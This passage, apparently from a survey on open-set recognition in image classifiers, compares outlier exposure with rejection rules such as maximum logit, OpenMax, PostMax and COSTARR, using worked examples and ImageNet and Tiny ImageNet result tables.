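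Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less reliable on altered pictures of known classes. Li and colleagues observed this in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 597 ImageNet classes as negatives. Wang and colleagues devised a measure that counts a decision as correct if the network accepts an image and names it correctly, or rejects an unfamiliar image that it would have misnamed. On this measure, softmax scores averaged 0.661 over all thresholds after normal training and 0.623 after outlier exposure with YFCC15M.

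*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equal targets with a condition on the deep features. Its method, RecOE, first rescales every feature vector to length 1, which discards the magnitude that the objectosphere loss trains. It learns one set of directions that captures most of the variation among known features and another that does the same for negative features. It then measures how closely each set reproduces an input's feature vector, and rejects inputs that the negative set reproduces better. Shen and colleagues describe the negative set as a stand-in for unknown data, so the method still depends on unknown classes sharing features with the negatives.

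## Rejecting unknown inputs without background data

Negative examples take work to collect and check, and on ImageNet, training on them helped networks reject unknown classes much less than it helped them reject the negative classes. An engineer could instead train a better classifier on the known classes alone, or keep the classifier and change the rejection rule. In several tests, these easier options improved rejection as much as training on negatives did.

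### Accuracy and rejection improve together

Vaze and colleagues tested whether classifiers that are more accurate on known classes are also better at rejecting unknown ones. They trained a small convolutional network with plain cross-entropy and with two versions of adversarial reciprocal points learning (ARPL), on datasets ranging from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on the known classes had a linear correlation of 0.95 with AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates known from unknown inputs.

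Part of that correlation probably comes from mixing datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to reject, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet, so the two measures would rise together even if improving a given classifier did not improve rejection. A second experiment avoids this by using only Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, and improving the training step by step. All rows after the first use the maximum logit score.

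| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Area under OSCR curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, softmax score | 64.3% | 0.689 | 0.514 |
| 100 epochs, maximum logit score | 64.3% | 0.696 | 0.507 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| Stronger random changes to the images | 79.8% | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 | 0.703 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 | 0.743 |
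| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 | 0.761 |

Across these settings the correlation was 0.93, but accuracy only partly explains the rise in AUROC. Label smoothing, which moves part of the training target from the correct class to all classes equally, accounts for most of the rise from 0.782 to 0.830, while accuracy rose by less than two points.

Vaze and colleagues compared networks of several designs on ImageNet. They took unknown classes from the full ImageNet collection, 1,000 of them far from the known classes in the WordNet tree and 1,000 close to them. The correlation was 0.88 for the close, "hard" classes and 0.63 for the distant, "easy" ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99. These figures are less certain because Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a later inspection that found an overlap of more than 40% between these unknown sets and the known classes.

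In the same data, similarity mattered more than the number of unknown classes. Switching from easy to hard unknown classes lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06, while increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. However, the openness formula of Scheirer and colleagues depends only on the number of classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A network that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data gives confidence scores that match its accuracy, so a better-trained network should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. But this is guaranteed only for inputs from the known classes.

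### Matching the specialised methods

With the improved training, a plain classifier caught up with methods designed for open-set recognition. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, as earlier papers reported it | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| Improved training, softmax score | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.827 |
| Improved training, maximum logit score | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.830 |
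| Counterfactual images, improved training | 0.899 | 0.872 | 0.626 |
| ARPL with generated images, improved training | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.825 |

Almost all earlier papers used the first row's 0.577 as the baseline for Tiny ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced that figure to published code that trained every network for only 30 epochs, so much of the progress those papers reported was over an undertrained classifier.

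The improved ARPL and the maximum logit score differed by 0.0003 on average over six benchmarks. The counterfactual-image method trains a background class on generated negatives. With the same improvements, it did worse than plain softmax on all three datasets in the table. OpenGAN's published results on these datasets are higher, but Vaze and colleagues left OpenGAN out because it needs real outliers to select its discriminator.

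### Why logits keep what softmax discards

Without biases, a logit is proportional to the length of the deep feature, so the largest logit falls when the feature gets shorter. The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits. Suppose a classifier trained on dog breeds sees a photograph of a husky, one of its known classes. The husky also resembles two other known breeds, and the logits are 20, 14 and 12. An unknown animal produces a weaker response, with logits of 10, 2 and 1. The softmax score is 0.997 for the husky and 0.9995 for the unknown animal, so any threshold that rejects the animal also rejects the husky. A threshold of 15 on the largest logit would accept the husky and reject the animal.

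This advantage depends on unknown inputs having shorter features than known ones, which doesn't happen in every network. The maximum logit score also ignores the other logits, which help show how certain the label is. An input with logits of 12, 12 and 0 scores higher than one with logits of 10, 2 and 1, even though the first input's top two classes are tied.

That may be why, in the first two rows of the Tiny ImageNet table, switching to logits raised AUROC but lowered the area under the OSCR curve, which counts a known input only if the classifier labels it correctly. Vaze and colleagues suggest instead that softmax scores are easier to separate because they leave out feature length.

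Bisgin and colleagues object to judging the maximum logit score by AUROC. In their ImageNet tests, that score had the highest AUROC on every protocol, but OpenMax beat it at low false positive rates on the dog classes. On the mixed protocol, P3, PROSER had the lowest AUROC of five rules applied to the ordinary network (0.795, against 0.836 for the maximum logit score) but the highest CCR at a false positive rate of 1% (0.246 against 0.211).

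The objection does not hold on P2, the hunting dogs. With the ordinary network, the maximum logit score outperformed the other rules there at false positive rates of 1% and 10% as well as in AUROC.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to reject an input when the network's pattern of responses to it is unusual for the class it most resembles. For example, an image of a great white shark normally also produces high logits for other sharks and large fish. An image built to fool the network may produce a high logit for the shark class but not for those related classes.

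The preparation uses only known training examples:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

For a new input, the fitted distribution of class *i* turns the distance from that class's average into a probability $W_i$ that the input is an outlier. OpenMax then lowers the logits of the top α classes and gives the amount removed to an extra "unknown" output:

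$$\hat{l}_i = l_i\,(1 - r_i W_i), \qquad \hat{l}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i l_i\, r_i W_i$$

The factor $r_i$ is (α − *i*)/α for the *i*-th ranked class, so with α = 10 it falls from 0.9 for the top class to zero for the tenth. (The algorithm printed in the paper uses the complement of $W_i$, which would penalise typical inputs, but the paper's text describes the rule given here.) The system then applies softmax to the new logits and rejects the input if "unknown" scores highest or the top score is below a threshold.

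Logits of 8, 3 and 1 give a top softmax score of 0.992. If α is 3 and the outlier probabilities are 0.9 for the first class and 0.3 for the second, the logits become 3.2, 2.7 and 1, and the unknown output gets a logit of 5.1. The unknown output's softmax score is then 0.80, so the system rejects the input. For a typical member of the first class, with the same initial logits but outlier probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9, the top score is 0.994.

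Bendale and Boult tested the rule on an early ImageNet network, with 50,000 known images, 15,000 images from other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, about 4% of the total. It did especially well on fooling images. Bendale and Boult expected it to miss unknown classes that are close variants of known ones, because their response patterns are too similar. Bisgin and colleagues measured distances between deep features instead of logits, and their results fit that expectation. OpenMax helped when the known classes were dogs and the unknown ones were objects, but hardly at all on P3.

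### PostMax and COSTARR

PostMax, a simpler method by Cruz and colleagues, divides the largest logit by the length of the deep feature, then uses a fitted generalized Pareto distribution, another model for extreme values, to convert the result into a probability. The conversion makes scores easier to interpret and compare with a threshold, but it doesn't change their ranking because the function is increasing. Any improvement in separating known from unknown inputs therefore comes from the division, which helps only if unknown inputs have longer features than known ones.

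Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that PostMax works for a reason its inventors did not identify. Many of the last layer's weights for "dog" are close to zero, because a feature that matters for cars or birds should not affect the "dog" logit. An unknown object can activate those features strongly and leave the "dog" logit almost unchanged.

According to the attenuation hypothesis, small weights help tell known classes apart but also discard evidence of novelty. This may explain why, as the familiarity hypothesis describes, networks respond to missing familiar features but not to unexpected new ones.

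Their method, COSTARR, therefore looks at features both before and after the weights act on them. It joins the deep feature F(x) and the list of products $F(x) \odot W_m$ for the top class *m* into one long vector, and compares its direction with the average vector for that class in the training data:

$$\text{similarity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(\text{angle to the class average})\right)$$

The final score is this similarity times the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

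An invented example with four features shows how the rules differ. The weights for "dog" are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the class average equals the first row, and logits from 0 to 10 map to values from 0 to 1.

| Input | Features | Largest logit | Logit divided by length | COSTARR similarity | COSTARR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 3, 2, 0.2, 0.1 | 8 | 2.21 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Unknown, extra features | 3, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
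| Unknown, weak features | 1.5, 1, 0.1, 0.05 | 4 | 2.21 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The maximum logit score misses the second input and PostMax misses the third. COSTARR ranks both below the dog. In a real network, the known images of one ImageNet class and the unknown images most confidently assigned to it had similar average logits, but the average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

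### COSTARR on ImageNet

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the rules on five networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which uses a threshold fixed in advance.

| Network | Unknown images | Maximum logit | Softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | NINCO | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | NINCO | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
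| Hiera-H | NINCO | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | iNaturalist | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| Hiera-H | iNaturalist | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.870 | 0.879 |

COSTARR had the highest accuracy on every network and every set of unknown images, including two sets not listed here. Its lead over PostMax on NINCO, the most carefully cleaned set, ranged from 0.001 to 0.070. The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of rule. Hiera-H with plain softmax scored 0.744 on NINCO, well above ResNet-50 with COSTARR.

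The maximum logit score did worse than softmax in every row. On NINCO, its AUROC was also lower on all five networks, for example 0.786 against 0.835 on Hiera-H. The advantage that Vaze and colleagues found on small benchmarks therefore does not hold for these large classifiers.

The ablation tests support part of the hypothesis. On Hiera-H with NINCO, the full method had an area under the OSCR curve of 0.812, compared with 0.809 for a version that used only F(x) and 0.807 for one that used only the weighted products. On ResNet-50 the figures were 0.699, 0.681 and 0.365, in the same order. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing features with a class average, which OpenMax already did. The two reduced versions also picked the label by similarity instead of by logit, so they differ from the full method in more than one way.

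COSTARR needs no negatives to compute its score, but Rabinowitz and colleagues used 10,000 images from other classes to set the threshold in their test. When they replaced these images with the hard ImageNet classes of Vaze and colleagues, the accuracy of ResNet-50 on NINCO fell from 0.693 to 0.627 with COSTARR and from 0.623 to 0.452 with PostMax.

### Recent changes to training

Kundu, Patil and Jaja (2025), in *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning*, change the temperature during training. They divide the logits by τ before computing the loss, and vary τ with the epoch *e* along a wave of period *P*:

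$$\tau(e) = \tau_{\text{low}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}})\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi e}{P}\right)$$

For cross-entropy, the temperature τ moves between 0.5 and 2 and stays high in the final epochs. The proposed explanation is that a low temperature first pushes different classes apart, and a higher one then makes each class more compact, while unknown inputs stay outside the classes. The schedule adds no computation.

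On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, it changed the AUROC of the cross-entropy baseline by less than 0.005. On fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, AUROC rose by up to 0.036 for easy unknown classes and 0.030 for hard ones, and the area under the OSCR curve rose by up to 0.043. Kundu and colleagues found that the benefit tends to grow with the number of known classes.

Their results also show that label smoothing can hurt performance. On aircraft with easy unknown classes, adding it to ordinary cross-entropy training lowered the area under the OSCR curve from 0.824 to 0.789.

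*SmoothOperator* adjusts label smoothing for each training example. Its measure of difficulty, *u*, is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The amount of smoothing is

$$\varepsilon_i = 2\varepsilon \cdot \text{sigmoid}(-|\alpha|\, u_i)$$

where ε is the usual amount and α sets how strongly it varies. With ε = 0.2 and |α| = 3, a clear example with *u* = −0.9 gets 0.375 and a misclassified one with *u* = 0.5 gets 0.073. The loss therefore pulls ambiguous examples firmly towards their class and relaxes its pull on the easy ones.

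The largest reported gain was a 4.7% relative increase in the area under the OSCR curve, from 0.645 to 0.675, with PostMax on hard aircraft classes. Most other changes were far smaller, some were negative, and many were within the variation between three training runs.

Differences between training recipes are much larger. The best method in *SmoothOperator* reached 77.3% accuracy on birds and an area under the OSCR curve of 0.689 for easy unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues had reported 86.2% and 0.798 on the same split in 2022, with a plain classifier that they pretrained differently and trained for three times as many epochs.

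### Overlapping features and the missing comparison

OpenMax, PostMax and COSTARR are post-processing methods, so they cannot separate a known input from an unknown one when the two have the same deep features. COSTARR can recover information that the last layer suppresses, but not information that earlier layers remove.

The results for hard unknown classes fit this limit. With *SmoothOperator*'s best method, plain softmax had a larger area under the OSCR curve than either the maximum logit score or PostMax on the hard classes of all three datasets. On hard birds, the area was 0.622 for softmax, 0.610 for the maximum logit score and 0.612 for PostMax. PostMax had the largest area on easy birds and easy aircraft.

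Training on negatives can change the features, so in principle it can help where a rejection rule cannot. The study by Bisgin and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, as it used the same ResNet-50 design and number of epochs throughout. The table gives the CCR against unknown classes at an FPR of 1%. A dash means no threshold reached that FPR.

| Protocol | Ordinary network, softmax | Ordinary network, maximum logit | Background class, softmax | EOS loss, softmax |
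|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.319 | 0.503 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| P2 | 0.189 | 0.280 | 0.147 | 0.231 |
| P3 | – | 0.211 | 0.241 | 0.294 |

Switching from softmax scores to logits, which requires no retraining, improved results more than either kind of training on negatives on P1 and P2, but less than both on P3. The EOS network can also be scored with other rules, which improves its results on P1.

Even this comparison does not clearly show which approach is better. The ordinary networks did not get the longer training, stronger augmentation or label smoothing that Vaze and colleagues recommend, and the networks trained on negatives saw many more images.

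Wang and colleagues also used one rejection rule for both kinds of training in their large-scale tests, and outlier exposure mostly lowered AUROC. However, their negatives were often far from the unknown classes.

Neither comparison includes PostMax or COSTARR. Rabinowitz and colleagues deliberately considered only rules for already-trained networks, so they did not compare COSTARR with training on negatives. None of these studies includes a fair test, which would give both approaches the same well-trained network design and the same choice of rejection rules, then measure CCR at low false positive rates on classes that neither had seen.
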